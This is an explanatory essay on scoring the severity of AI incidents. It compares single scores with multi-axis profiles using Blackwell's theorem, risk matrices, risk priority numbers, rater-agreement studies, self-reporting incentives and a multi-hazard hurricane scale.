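In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell proved a general result about when one source of information is better than another for every possible purpose. In the modern terms used in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one source is a **garbling** of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by adding noise or throwing away detail. A severity score is a garbling of the profile because anyone can calculate it from the ratings alone.

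The theorem has two halves. The first is that if one source is a garbling of another, every rational decision-maker does at least as well with the original, whatever their prior beliefs and goals. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) puts this in terms of expected utility, the average value of the results, which garbling can lower but cannot raise. This holds for severity scores because someone who has the profile can always calculate the score and do what they would have done with the score alone.

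The other half is that if a source is not a garbling of another, it is more useful for at least one decision. The maximum and the average can't be calculated from each other. The maximum separates A from D, and the average separates A from an incident rated 4 on every axis. Each rule is therefore more useful for some decisions, and neither is better for everyone.

The theorem assumes that reading a profile takes no staff time, so it does not prove that registers should publish only profiles. A regulator with 500 reports on the four-axis form would have 2,000 ratings to read, which would leave staff less time to investigate. In the example above, the profile is worth reading only if that time costs less than 6 per incident. If most reports concern trivial faults, the regulator may do better to sort them by a single number first, then read the profiles of those near the top.

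The theorem also assumes a single decision-maker. Suppose the police and a server company can achieve something only if they work on the same incident. If the police sort the profiles by breadth and start with A while the company sorts by containment and starts with C, both waste their time. With a shared ranking, even a crude one, they would start with the same incident. But they could also do that by agreeing in advance to sort by containment, so they need a common rule and have no reason to discard the ratings.

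### Why an average of levels can mislead

An average loses information, and it can also put incidents in an order that the ratings do not support. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains this problem using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also gives meaningful differences. A ratio scale, such as weight, also gives meaningful ratios, so one thing can be twice another. Adding requires at least an interval scale, and multiplying requires a ratio scale.

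The numbers on a severity form usually only label ranked levels. Krisper lists several ways to number the same five ranks, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both keep the levels in order, so if the raters have established only the order, neither is more correct. The table shows average scores for incidents B and D under three numberings. The third is invented, and its steps get smaller towards the top.

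| Numbers for the five levels | Average for B | Average for D | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 6 | 4 | B |
| 0, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 4.5 | 5 | D |

No rater has changed a rating, yet the permanent injury first ties with the payroll error, then ranks as more severe, and then as less severe. Anyone who uses the average is assuming something about the size of the steps, whether or not they realise it. The decimals in the CVSS formula rest on the same kind of assumption.

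The maximum rule avoids this problem as long as all the axes use the same numbers, because B's worst rating is higher than D's under any numbering that keeps the order. Doshi (2026) chose the rule for that reason in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, describing severity as "ordinal, not additive". Doshi had six small language models, three of them with extra medical training, answer 200 real patient questions. Three other AI models then rated each answer from 0 to 5 on six kinds of risky language, including dosages, treatment instructions and overconfident claims. The overall score was the worst of the six ratings, and Doshi also reported how many kinds were present.

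On the overall score, the six models nearly tied, with averages between 1.24 and 1.43. The separate ratings showed that two of the medical models made riskier overconfident claims than the general models Doshi paired them with, by 0.20 and 0.26 of a level on average, but were less risky in how they mentioned high-alert medications, such as insulin. These differences are small but, according to the statistical tests, unlikely to be due to chance. A clinic that saw them might add a check for unhedged diagnoses, but from the overall scores alone it would conclude that medical training made no difference.

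Doshi only partly avoids the ordinal problem. The scores are averages over three judges and 200 answers, and averaging assumes that the levels are equally spaced, an assumption the maximum rule avoids. Anyone who wants one figure for a whole group of incidents will also be tempted to average. It is safer to report the share of incidents at each level, or the share at level 4 and above, because counting does not depend on how far apart the levels are.

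### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high, so the grid is a rule for combining two axes into one rating. Health services, water suppliers and armed forces use risk matrices. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that they can be worse than useless, and critics of ordinal scoring have cited him since.

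Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which compares two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. On the matrix in an American military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second gets a higher severity rating because each spill is larger. The matrix therefore rates the first leak a medium risk and the second a high risk, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

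Cox's more general argument is about risks whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse events are rarer. Suppose both range from 0 to 1, the true risk is their product, and the matrix divides each axis at 0.5. A risk's rating is low if both values are below 0.5, medium if only one is above, and high if both are above. Now suppose the two values always add up to 0.75.

| Severity | Likelihood | True risk | Label in the matrix |
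|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Under these assumptions, every medium risk is smaller than every low one. An official who always dealt with the medium risk first would be wrong every time, while one who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The example is artificial, but Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 to place 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood in a matrix. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The "low" label covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, but the matrix put none of the 12 infections in the wrong order. Vatanpour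 and colleagues found reversals only after adding four made-up infections that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these were rated medium, although their calculated risks were 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

Even their "true" risks rest partly on judgment, because the team assigned each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. They concluded that people should not abandon risk matrices altogether, but should not base decisions on the result alone. That seems a fair reading of their evidence, since the matrix hid large differences between real risks but reversals took some effort to find.

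An AI register could have the same problem with a grid of breadth against harm per person. Faults that reach millions of people are often mild, such as giving the wrong tax deadline, and many of the worst injuries affect one person. If the register's incidents follow that pattern, the grid will be least reliable for the comparisons that people argue about most. The register's maintainers can check by calculating the correlation between the two axes in their own data, as Vatanpour and colleagues did.

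### The risk priority number

Engineers often multiply ratings on three axes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection, where 10 is the hardest to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives the **risk priority number** (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team usually starts with the failures with the highest numbers.

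There are 1,000 combinations of ratings but only 120 different products, according to *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018), and none of them lies between 901 and 999. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, point out that 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. For example, these two failures both have an RPN of 120:

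| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail without warning | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Seat fabric fades | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 |

The effect of one more point also depends on the other ratings. Raising severity by a point adds 64 to the RPN if the other two ratings are both 8, but only 1 if they are both 1.

Several researchers have proposed other formulas. Adding the three ratings removes the gaps but leaves only 28 possible values, and as many as 75 combinations share one of them. An exponential formula produces 220 values, but they cover such a wide range that Ciani and colleagues consider the results very hard to interpret. They conclude that every alternative has drawbacks and that the original RPN is still suitable in many cases. Counting distinct values is a poor way to choose between formulas, because no formula could produce more of them than listing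 the three ratings separately. It matters more whether failures that share a number need the same treatment, and the brakes and the seat fabric clearly do not.

Krisper also objects that easier detection lowers the RPN a lot without making the hazard any less severe. The lower score is defensible for a product still in design, because a fault that inspectors will catch at the factory is less likely to hurt anyone. It makes much less sense for incidents that have already happened, because an AI register that copied the formula would give lower scores to harms that people noticed quickly.

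The RPN remains in use despite these criticisms. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses it to compare ways of checking that a machine for proton therapy, a cancer treatment, will deliver the planned dose. The report cautions that the resulting figures do not directly measure dose or patient outcomes, and only indicate where extra checks should help most. But *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes a newer standard that replaces the RPN with a rating called Action Priority, which engineers look up in a table, much as CISA's analysts use a decision tree for software flaws.

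### What a joint ranking of AI harms found

Researchers can try such methods on AI incidents using data from MIT's AI Incident Tracker. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from a June 2026 copy of the data, covering ten kinds of harm. Each incident has three severity ratings for each kind: direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the description only implies. That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in total.

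*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) first uses a one-dimensional score called AIH, which is higher when more of the ratings are near the top of the scale. The paper calculates AIH separately for direct, indirect and implied harm. It then considers all three together, using a measure borrowed from the study of inequality.

Economists draw a Lorenz curve by lining people up from poorest to richest and plotting the share of all income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. The Gini index measures how far the curve is from perfect equality. If people differ in several ways at once, such as income, land and savings, there is no single order to line them up in. To build a **Lorenz zonoid**, researchers instead take every possible group of people and plot the group's share of each quantity as a point. These points outline a solid shape, from which researchers can calculate Gini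 indices for several quantities at once.

In this study, the five severity levels take the place of the people. The three quantities are the numbers of direct, indirect and implied ratings at each level. Five levels give 32 possible groups of levels, including the empty one. The joint index is high if most ratings are at the same level and low if they are spread evenly across the levels. The table shows four of the ten kinds of harm.

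| Kind of harm | AIH, direct | AIH, implied | Joint index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.368 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.461 |

Financial harm ranks fourth of the ten kinds of harm for direct harm but first for implied harm, so a regulator who looked only at direct harm might give fraud and lost income too low a priority.

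The joint index nearly reverses the order. Environmental harm ranks first, followed by harm to infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy, while malicious content ranks last. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the top-ranked harms may deserve closer examination when officials set priorities.

This suggestion is hard to defend, because the joint index ignores the order of the levels. If every rating were at one level, the formula would give 0.4619, whether that level was the mildest or the worst. Environmental harm has 0.4612, so almost all of its ratings must be at the same level. The AIH scores show that this is level 1, the lowest. Environmental harm has an AIH of 0.2499 for direct harm, and the score would be 0.25 if every rating were at level 1. The tracker also gives level 1 to incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so environmental harm seems to lead the joint ranking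 because hardly any of the incidents harmed the environment.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, and they advise officials to look at the AIH scores as well. But someone who saw only the joint ranking could easily send money to the wrong place, because combining the three sets of ratings into one number loses the order of the levels.

For ranked data, the AIH score treats the steps between levels as equal, although its designers wanted to avoid assuming any distance between them. Vei and colleagues explain that the score is then a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks. Rankings based on it also vary with the data. When Vei and colleagues applied it to incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, political and physical harms came first. In the MIT data, harms to democracy and physical harms are sixth and seventh for direct harm. These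 results do not contradict each other, because the two collections use different categories and raters, but neither ranking alone is a safe basis for a budget.

### The case for stating the weights

Vei and colleagues start from the practical point that organisations cannot deal with every risk at once and have to choose. Someone who pays to prevent incidents like A instead of incidents like B has decided that breadth matters more than irreversibility, at least in that case. If the choice does not come from a published rule, it still gives each axis a weight, but nobody else can see or question those weights.

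Hidden weights can also waste money. Suppose a health regulator spends money to prevent one permanent injury when the same money could prevent 1,000 leaks of private records. A privacy regulator could prevent one more permanent injury by allowing 20 more leaks, but chooses not to. If both reversed their choices, there would be the same number of injuries and 980 fewer leaks. This can happen when the regulators use different exchange rates between injuries and leaks, even if neither is wrong about how bad an injury is. They are unlikely to notice as long as neither writes its rate down.

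Stated weights also turn a vague argument into a narrower one. Take B, the permanent injury, and D, the payroll error. If people accept equal steps between levels, a weighted mean ranks B above D when

weight of irreversibility > (weight of breadth + weight of containment) / 2

and ranks D above B when the inequality goes the other way. The weight of detection makes no difference, because both incidents have a 2 on that axis. Two officials who disagree about B and D can therefore stop comparing an allergic patient with several hundred underpaid workers and discuss whether irreversibility should count for more than the other two axes do on average. They can also test a range of weights. If every weighting that anyone is prepared to defend gives the same order, they don't need to agree on one.

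Research on judgment gives some support to simple formulas. According to eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on a personal blog, simple weighted scores can outperform intuition, provided that somebody has checked their predictions against what happened. The post, like Krisper, criticizes common scoring methods because people often use them without any such check. Checking is difficult for AI incidents. People can find out whether a score predicted lawsuits or repair costs correctly, but no later event reveals how severe an incident "really" was.

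The post also recommends multi-attribute utility theory, which derives a scoring rule from basic principles of consistent choice. An analyst asks the people in charge what they would give up on one axis to improve another, rather than assuming that level 4 is worth twice as much as level 2. For example, would they accept an error that reaches ten times as many people if it became fully reversible? With enough answers, the analyst can assign a value to each level on each axis. These values represent more than rank order, so adding them is legitimate if the people in charge judge each axis the same way regardless of the other ratings.

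That condition often fails for harm per person and breadth. Going from 10 victims to 10,000 matters much more if each of them loses an eye than if each loses a dollar, so a rule that adds a fixed amount for breadth will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Krisper prefers to drop the levels and estimate real quantities, with a range for the uncertainty. A register can do this for money and for the number of people affected, but there is no agreed unit for lost dignity or for damage to public trust. A computed score for such harms will always contain somebody's judgment about how bad they are, and whoever publishes the weights should state whose judgment it is.

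## Whether raters can score the axes consistently and honestly

Stating the weights helps only if the ratings they multiply are reliable. Supporters of severity profiles assume that rating an incident on five axes provides more information than giving it a single score. Sceptics reply that the first report of an AI incident is often a few lines from someone who doesn't yet know what happened, so five guessed scores may be no more informative than one.

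Blackwell's theorem applies only to an overall score calculated from a profile of axis ratings. A rater who judges overall severity directly may consider things the axes leave out, and that single judgement could be more accurate than a set of careless ratings. Whether one number or several axes is better therefore depends on how well raters do in practice.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a rating scheme by having two people rate the same cases independently. The share of identical ratings can be misleading, because two raters who mark nearly everything as harmless will agree most of the time whatever they read. A statistic called **kappa** corrects for this:

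kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose each of two raters marks 90% of incidents as harmless and 10% as harmful. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 88%, kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or only about 0.33. For ranked levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

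### How consistently experts rate software flaws

The best evidence comes from CVSS. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work and had each of them rate four flaws. They chose common types of flaw and focused on three metrics that experienced users had found troublesome, so the results probably overstate the disagreement on a typical metric.

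Participants were least consistent on scope (whether damage can cross a security boundary). They split about 60/40 on every flaw used to test it. One participant wrote that asking ten people would produce "10 coin tosses". FIRST dropped the metric in CVSS version 4.0.

Participants also disagreed about whether an attack needs the victim to do something. In one case, the attacker plants code in a web page that runs when anyone opens the page. The official guidance counts opening the page as an action by the victim, but only 58% of participants did. This choice can change a flaw's severity band. If an analyst decided that Heartbleed required an action by the victim, its score would fall from 7.5 (High) to 6.5 (Medium).

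Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two of the flaws, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 fell in a different band. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

Published ratings vary too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) examined 44,180 flaws rated by both the US National Vulnerability Database and another organisation, often the software's maker. For 73% of these organisations, the two sources differed on at least one metric for the typical flaw. Ratings from a single organisation could also be inconsistent. Of 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type of weakness and product, 75 contained flaws that Microsoft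 had rated differently.

Not all of these differences are mistakes. Microsoft's descriptions may come from templates that omit real differences between flaws. A company that ships software with extra protections switched on can also rightly rate a flaw as less dangerous than the original developer does. Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved since 2025.

### How consistently people and models rate AI incidents

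According to MIT's AI Incident Tracker, its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The tracker's website lists the article on this as forthcoming, but MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives pilot results. Two experts independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each for 10 kinds of harm. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, which researchers usually describe as "fair". Several language models matched or exceeded that figure.

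The two experts' agreement of 0.31 is a low standard for the models to meet, and the comparison also favours the models. The 0.31 measures how well the experts agreed before they discussed the cases, while each model was compared with the ratings they agreed on afterwards. Discussion probably removed some slips, which would make the agreed ratings easier to match than either expert's own. However, most of the 100 ratings presumably concerned kinds of harm that had not occurred, and kappa can be low in such cases even when raw agreement is high.

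In an earlier check, Mylius estimated in 2025 that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, on a scale with only a few levels. These gaps were more common in categories that depend on how a report is worded than in those that depend on numbers.

One advantage of language models for statistics is that they can be consistent. In MIT's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time when it classified an incident repeatedly, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. A consistent model can still repeat the same mistake, but a constant bias distorts trends less than a changing one. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with its updated model and instructions, which should prevent the switch from looking like a change in the incidents.

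Two other studies suggest that people find it easier to name a harm than to judge how bad it is or could have been. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random sample of 150. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts assessed the safety of AI in mental health. The table lists each study's own agreement statistic. These all equal 1 for perfect agreement but are not directly comparable.

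| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Kind of harm | 0.73 (alpha) |
| Jiao and colleagues | How the system failed | 0.67 (alpha) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether a worse outcome was plausible | 0.58 (kappa) |
| MIT | EU AI Act risk level | 0.56 (weighted kappa) |
| MIT | Severity of each kind of harm | 0.31 (weighted kappa) |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Severity of potential harm | 0.19 (intraclass correlation) |
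| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Likelihood of potential harm | 0.16 (intraclass correlation) |

Jiao and colleagues cite a common rule that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Even their best result falls in the tentative range.

MIT's two rows offer only limited support for a single number. The experts agreed better on one risk level than on ten severity ratings, but the EU AI Act's risk levels mainly concern a system's purpose rather than the damage an incident did, and the figure of 0.56 is based on only 10 ratings. A proper test would have the same people rate the same incidents both ways.

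Using more raters helps if their errors are random. Averaging the three mental health experts' severity ratings raised reliability from 0.19 to 0.41, and by the standard formula it would take seven experts to reach 0.60, the study's threshold for "good". However, the experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and their disagreement was systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Averaging their ratings would hide that disagreement and produce a middling score that perhaps none of them believed.

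### Facts that nobody can recover

Better training can't supply facts that a report lacks. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the database, which several of them help to run. They concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, even if the law requires reporting.

Cause is hard to establish, partly because nobody can rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise. To say that a chatbot caused an injury is to say that the injury would not have happened without it. The extent of harm can be just as hard to establish. A company may not have logged what its system did, or someone may have destroyed the logs. If customers can modify the system, the developer may not know which version failed.

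Some incidents also lack clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record one enormous incident or thousands of small ones, and the choice would greatly change the breadth rating.

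Clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the database's annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to a case. Annotators are especially likely to disagree about intangible harms, where it can be hard to say whether harm occurred at all.

Public reports can contain too little information to support even broad conclusions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used only the AI Incident Database to divide the history of self-driving car incidents into phases. Agreement with California's mandatory reports was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.062). They classified trends rather than the severity of individual crashes, but a severity rater working from the database's news stories would be missing the same information.

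### An overall impression that colours every axis

A rater who has just read about a child's death may give high ratings on every axis, including breadth, even if the fault affected nobody else. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The severity profile then repeats one judgement on every axis, and readers may mistake the agreement between axes for independent confirmation.

The halo effect also makes a computed score less accurate. Leaving aside objections to averaging levels, suppose each of four ratings is typically off by one level. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the average is typically off by only half a level. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically off by √[(1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4], or about 0.84 of a level, so the extra axes add work but remove little of the error.

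Raters sometimes deliberately choose ratings on each axis to fit their overall impression. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' study thought that a minor weakness deserved a low score, so they claimed that an attacker would need physical access to the machine. The curl developer who looked for ratings that would produce an acceptable score did much the same.

A single overall level hides this problem because the rater's general impression is the whole rating. With a profile, an auditor can at least notice that someone rated breadth at 5 when the logs show one victim. A form can reduce the problem by asking for counts and dates where possible and by showing the computed score only after the rater has entered every answer. Different people can also rate different axes.

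Anchored examples, short cases that fix the meaning of each level, help with axes that have no natural count. One might read "level 3: the agency took four months to repay everyone in full". MIT's pilot gives some evidence that clearer instructions help. Four of the eight language models initially agreed with the experts on EU AI Act risk levels less than chance would predict. After the team added five clarifications, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other. But the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so they may work less well on new ones.

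### Missing facts that become low scores

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists "missing data treated as absence of harm" among the main problems with counting incidents. The MIT tracker's Negligible level has this problem because it includes unreported harms. The severity scale in the slides *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*, adapted partly from Mylius's, rounds ambiguous cases down.

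Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database, by contrast, told Zhang and colleagues that they may assume the worst when a description lacks key facts. Missing information can therefore lower a score under one scheme and raise it under another.

An "unknown" option avoids both assumptions. Suppose a register has 100 reports, of which 10 describe permanent harm, 50 describe reversible harm, and 40 say nothing about recovery. If raters enter the 40 as reversible, permanent harm appears in 10% of incidents. If they enter "unknown", a researcher can see that the true share is between 10% and 50%. That range is wide but accurate, and the "unknown" entries show the register's staff which incidents to investigate. Jiao and colleagues followed this practice when they left 112 incidents without a category for harm to individuals because the reports did not support one.

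Raters with only partial information can enter a range. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, some of which covered many cases, and the team used a language model to estimate that the total was between 10,014 and 110,025. If each conversation involved a different person, that would be a 4 or a 5 on the breadth scale described earlier. The team's method requires analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

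A single number is easier to assign when data are missing, because the rater can judge from the available facts without having to fill in a field for recovery. But nobody who reads the number can tell which facts were missing. A register can keep this information. Giudici and colleagues describe columns in the MIT data for confidence and for notes on what the reports left out, though people who use only the severity levels will not see them.

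### Ratings that change as facts arrive

Even a careful first rating can turn out to be wrong. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose AI-assisted heart analysis found no problem in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst, not the software.

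On a profile, the harm to the patient would stay the same and only the entry for the cause would change. A single rating of the AI incident might drop from serious to nothing, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the patient had recovered. The same problem can occur when a rating rises, as it did for Fukushima.

A single number changes less often, as with asteroid 2024 YR4, because small corrections may not cross a boundary between levels. That stability helps the public but not investigators who need to know what has changed.

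A register can handle revisions by dating every rating and keeping the old ones. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme that also labels facts about an incident's technical causes as "known" or "potential", so that editors can upgrade or downgrade them as evidence arrives. Researchers should compare incidents at the same age, for example one year after discovery. If they compared first ratings of last month's incidents with final ratings of incidents from 2024, the recent ones could look milder only because victims had not yet come forward.

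### When a company rates its own incident

Careful definitions do not help much if the rater wants a particular answer. Suppose the law requires a company to notify a regulator of any incident at level 4 or above. A company that only has to give one overall judgement can enter a 3 and defend it as a reasonable opinion. Understating the severity is riskier if the company must instead report how many people received dangerous advice, because its logs, a former employee or a court may later show that the number was wrong.

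A profile also contains ratings that are harder to check, such as how easily victims can recover, and a company will understate those first. How much this helps the company depends on the aggregation rule. Take an incident with a 4 for breadth, a 4 for harm per person, and a 2 each for reversibility and containment. If an average of 3 triggers the duty, the company can avoid it by lowering any one rating by one level, so it can pick the rating that is hardest to check. If any 4 triggers the duty, the company has to lower both 4s, including the breadth rating, which could be checked against its logs.

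Reports on medical devices show that reporters who choose an event's category themselves can mislabel deaths. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals report device problems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and label each event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) used software and manual checks to search the written descriptions for signs that a patient had died. About 23% of the reports that the search flagged but reporters had not labelled as deaths did describe a death. These roughly 31,600 reports made up 17% of all the deaths found. The labels mattered because death was the only category in which the FDA routinely reviewed every event.

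These reporters wrote that the patient had died but chose a milder category. Researchers could find the deaths only because the FDA collected the facts separately from the category.

The study does not show that reporters were dishonest. The FDA requires the death label if the device may have contributed to the death or if the cause is unknown, so some reporters may have correctly concluded that the device played no part, while others may have been careless. Labels can also overstate a device's role. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI medical devices and found only two labelled as deaths, and both reports indicated that the device was not responsible.

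Software makers that rate their own flaws provide another test of honesty, since they may want to look good. Zhang and colleagues' regression predicts that a software maker will score a flaw roughly 0.3 points below the national database. They write that when these companies disagree with the database, they tend to score flaws 1.2 points *higher*, but that figure compares software makers with other organisations. Comparing them with the database requires adding the regression's constant of about −1.5. The resulting gap is small, and it could reflect better knowledge of the product as easily as self-interest.

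The medical evidence applies only partly to AI. A manufacturer cannot easily conceal a patient's death, because the hospital and the family usually know about it. But an AI developer may be the only one with the logs that show how many people a fault affected. A factual question deters lying only if somebody can check the answer, so regulators would need the power to inspect those logs.

The lesson about wording carries over better. A question such as "Did the AI system cause a death?" lets a company answer no if it doubts that the system was the cause, and the regulator may never learn that anyone died. A form can instead have separate questions about whether anyone died and whether the system may have contributed. A company that disputes its responsibility would still have to disclose the death.

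## How people respond to one rating and to several

Ratings on several axes can all be accurate and still not help the people who read them. Supporters of a single number often argue that neither the public nor professionals who must act quickly can take in more than one rating. The closest evidence comes from weather warnings, terrorism alerts and software outages.

### A hurricane scale with three ratings and a total

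The hurricane category used in the United States measures only wind. *Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones* (Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues, 2021) proposes the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which rates wind, storm surge and rain separately from 1 to 5, then combines them into an overall category that can go as high as 6. Forecasters could publish the overall category with the three separate ratings, so the scale shows how a single score can be computed from several ratings and reported alongside them.

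The aggregation rule has three parts:

- The overall category is never lower than the highest of the three ratings.
- Two hazards that share a rating of 3 or more raise the overall category by one.
- A storm gets a 6 if two hazards are at 5, or if two are at 4 and the third is at 5.

This is the maximum rule with an addition for storms that are dangerous in more than one way.

Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, tried the scale on 4,000 residents of US coastal states. They wrote warnings about ten fictional hurricanes, including these five:

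| Storm | Wind | Surge | Rain | Saffir-Simpson category | New overall category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 120 mph (3) | 8 feet (2) | 8 inches (1) | 3 | 3 |
| Chi | 120 mph (3) | 8 feet (2) | 24 inches (4) | 3 | 4 |
| Phi | 120 mph (3) | 20 feet (5) | 12 inches (2) | 3 | 5 |
| Nu | 85 mph (1) | 10 feet (4) | 31 inches (5) | 1 | 5 |
| Theta | 145 mph (4) | 20 feet (5) | 31 inches (5) | 4 | 6 |

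Participants imagined living in a place called Home City and read all ten warnings in random order. Everyone saw the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. One group also saw the Saffir-Simpson category, while the other saw the new overall category and the three ratings in brackets. After each warning, participants named the main hazard, said on a five-point scale how likely they were to leave, and chose precautions such as sandbags.

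| Average result | Saffir-Simpson | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Storms, out of 10, whose main hazard people named correctly | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to leave, for the four storms that the new scale put at least two categories higher | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to leave, for the two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The improvement in naming the hazard is large, but the test favoured the new scale. The correct answer was whichever hazard had the highest rating on that scale, and only one group saw those ratings. Someone who thought Tau's 8-foot surge was more dangerous than its wind would have been marked wrong, although surge causes 49% of US hurricane deaths and wind only 8%, according to figures Mol and colleagues cite. Knowing the main hazard still seems useful, because people who named rain or surge were more likely to plan for sandbags, and people who named wind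 were more likely to protect their windows.

Scores varied widely around the average of 3.7. Many people in the new-scale group got all ten storms right, but a surprisingly large number in both groups got none or one. Strict marking partly explains the low scores, since more lenient criteria doubled the average across both groups from 2.5 to 5, with the new scale still ahead. People who clicked for more detail or spent longer on the page did worse, probably because they were already unsure and went looking for an answer, and the extra maps didn't make up for their not understanding the message at first.

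The results on evacuation are harder to interpret. Phi was a 5 on the new scale and a 3 on the old one, so the higher overall number alone could have persuaded more people to leave. The two storms with equal categories are a cleaner comparison because both groups saw the same overall number. For those storms, adding the separate ratings made people less willing to leave, and the drop was about twice as large as the rise for the dangerous storms. Mol and colleagues had predicted no difference. They suggest that an 8-foot surge sounds alarming until people see it labeled as only a category 2.

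Another possibility is that a 3 seemed mild to people who had just read about several 5s. Six of the ten storms were above category 3 on the new scale, compared with two on the old one. In a real hurricane season, most people would not see ten warnings in a quarter of an hour.

Whether the drop is a problem depends on the storm. Staying home may be sensible in a category 2 hurricane, but one of the two storms was a category 3, which many people treat as the threshold for evacuating. Hurricane Sally, a category 2 storm in 2020, brought around 30 inches of rain. When researchers surveyed people about it, several said they typically evacuate only for category 3 and above, and many said the rain had surprised them. The category measures wind, but some people were using it as a rule for the whole storm, which is some evidence that the public misreads it.

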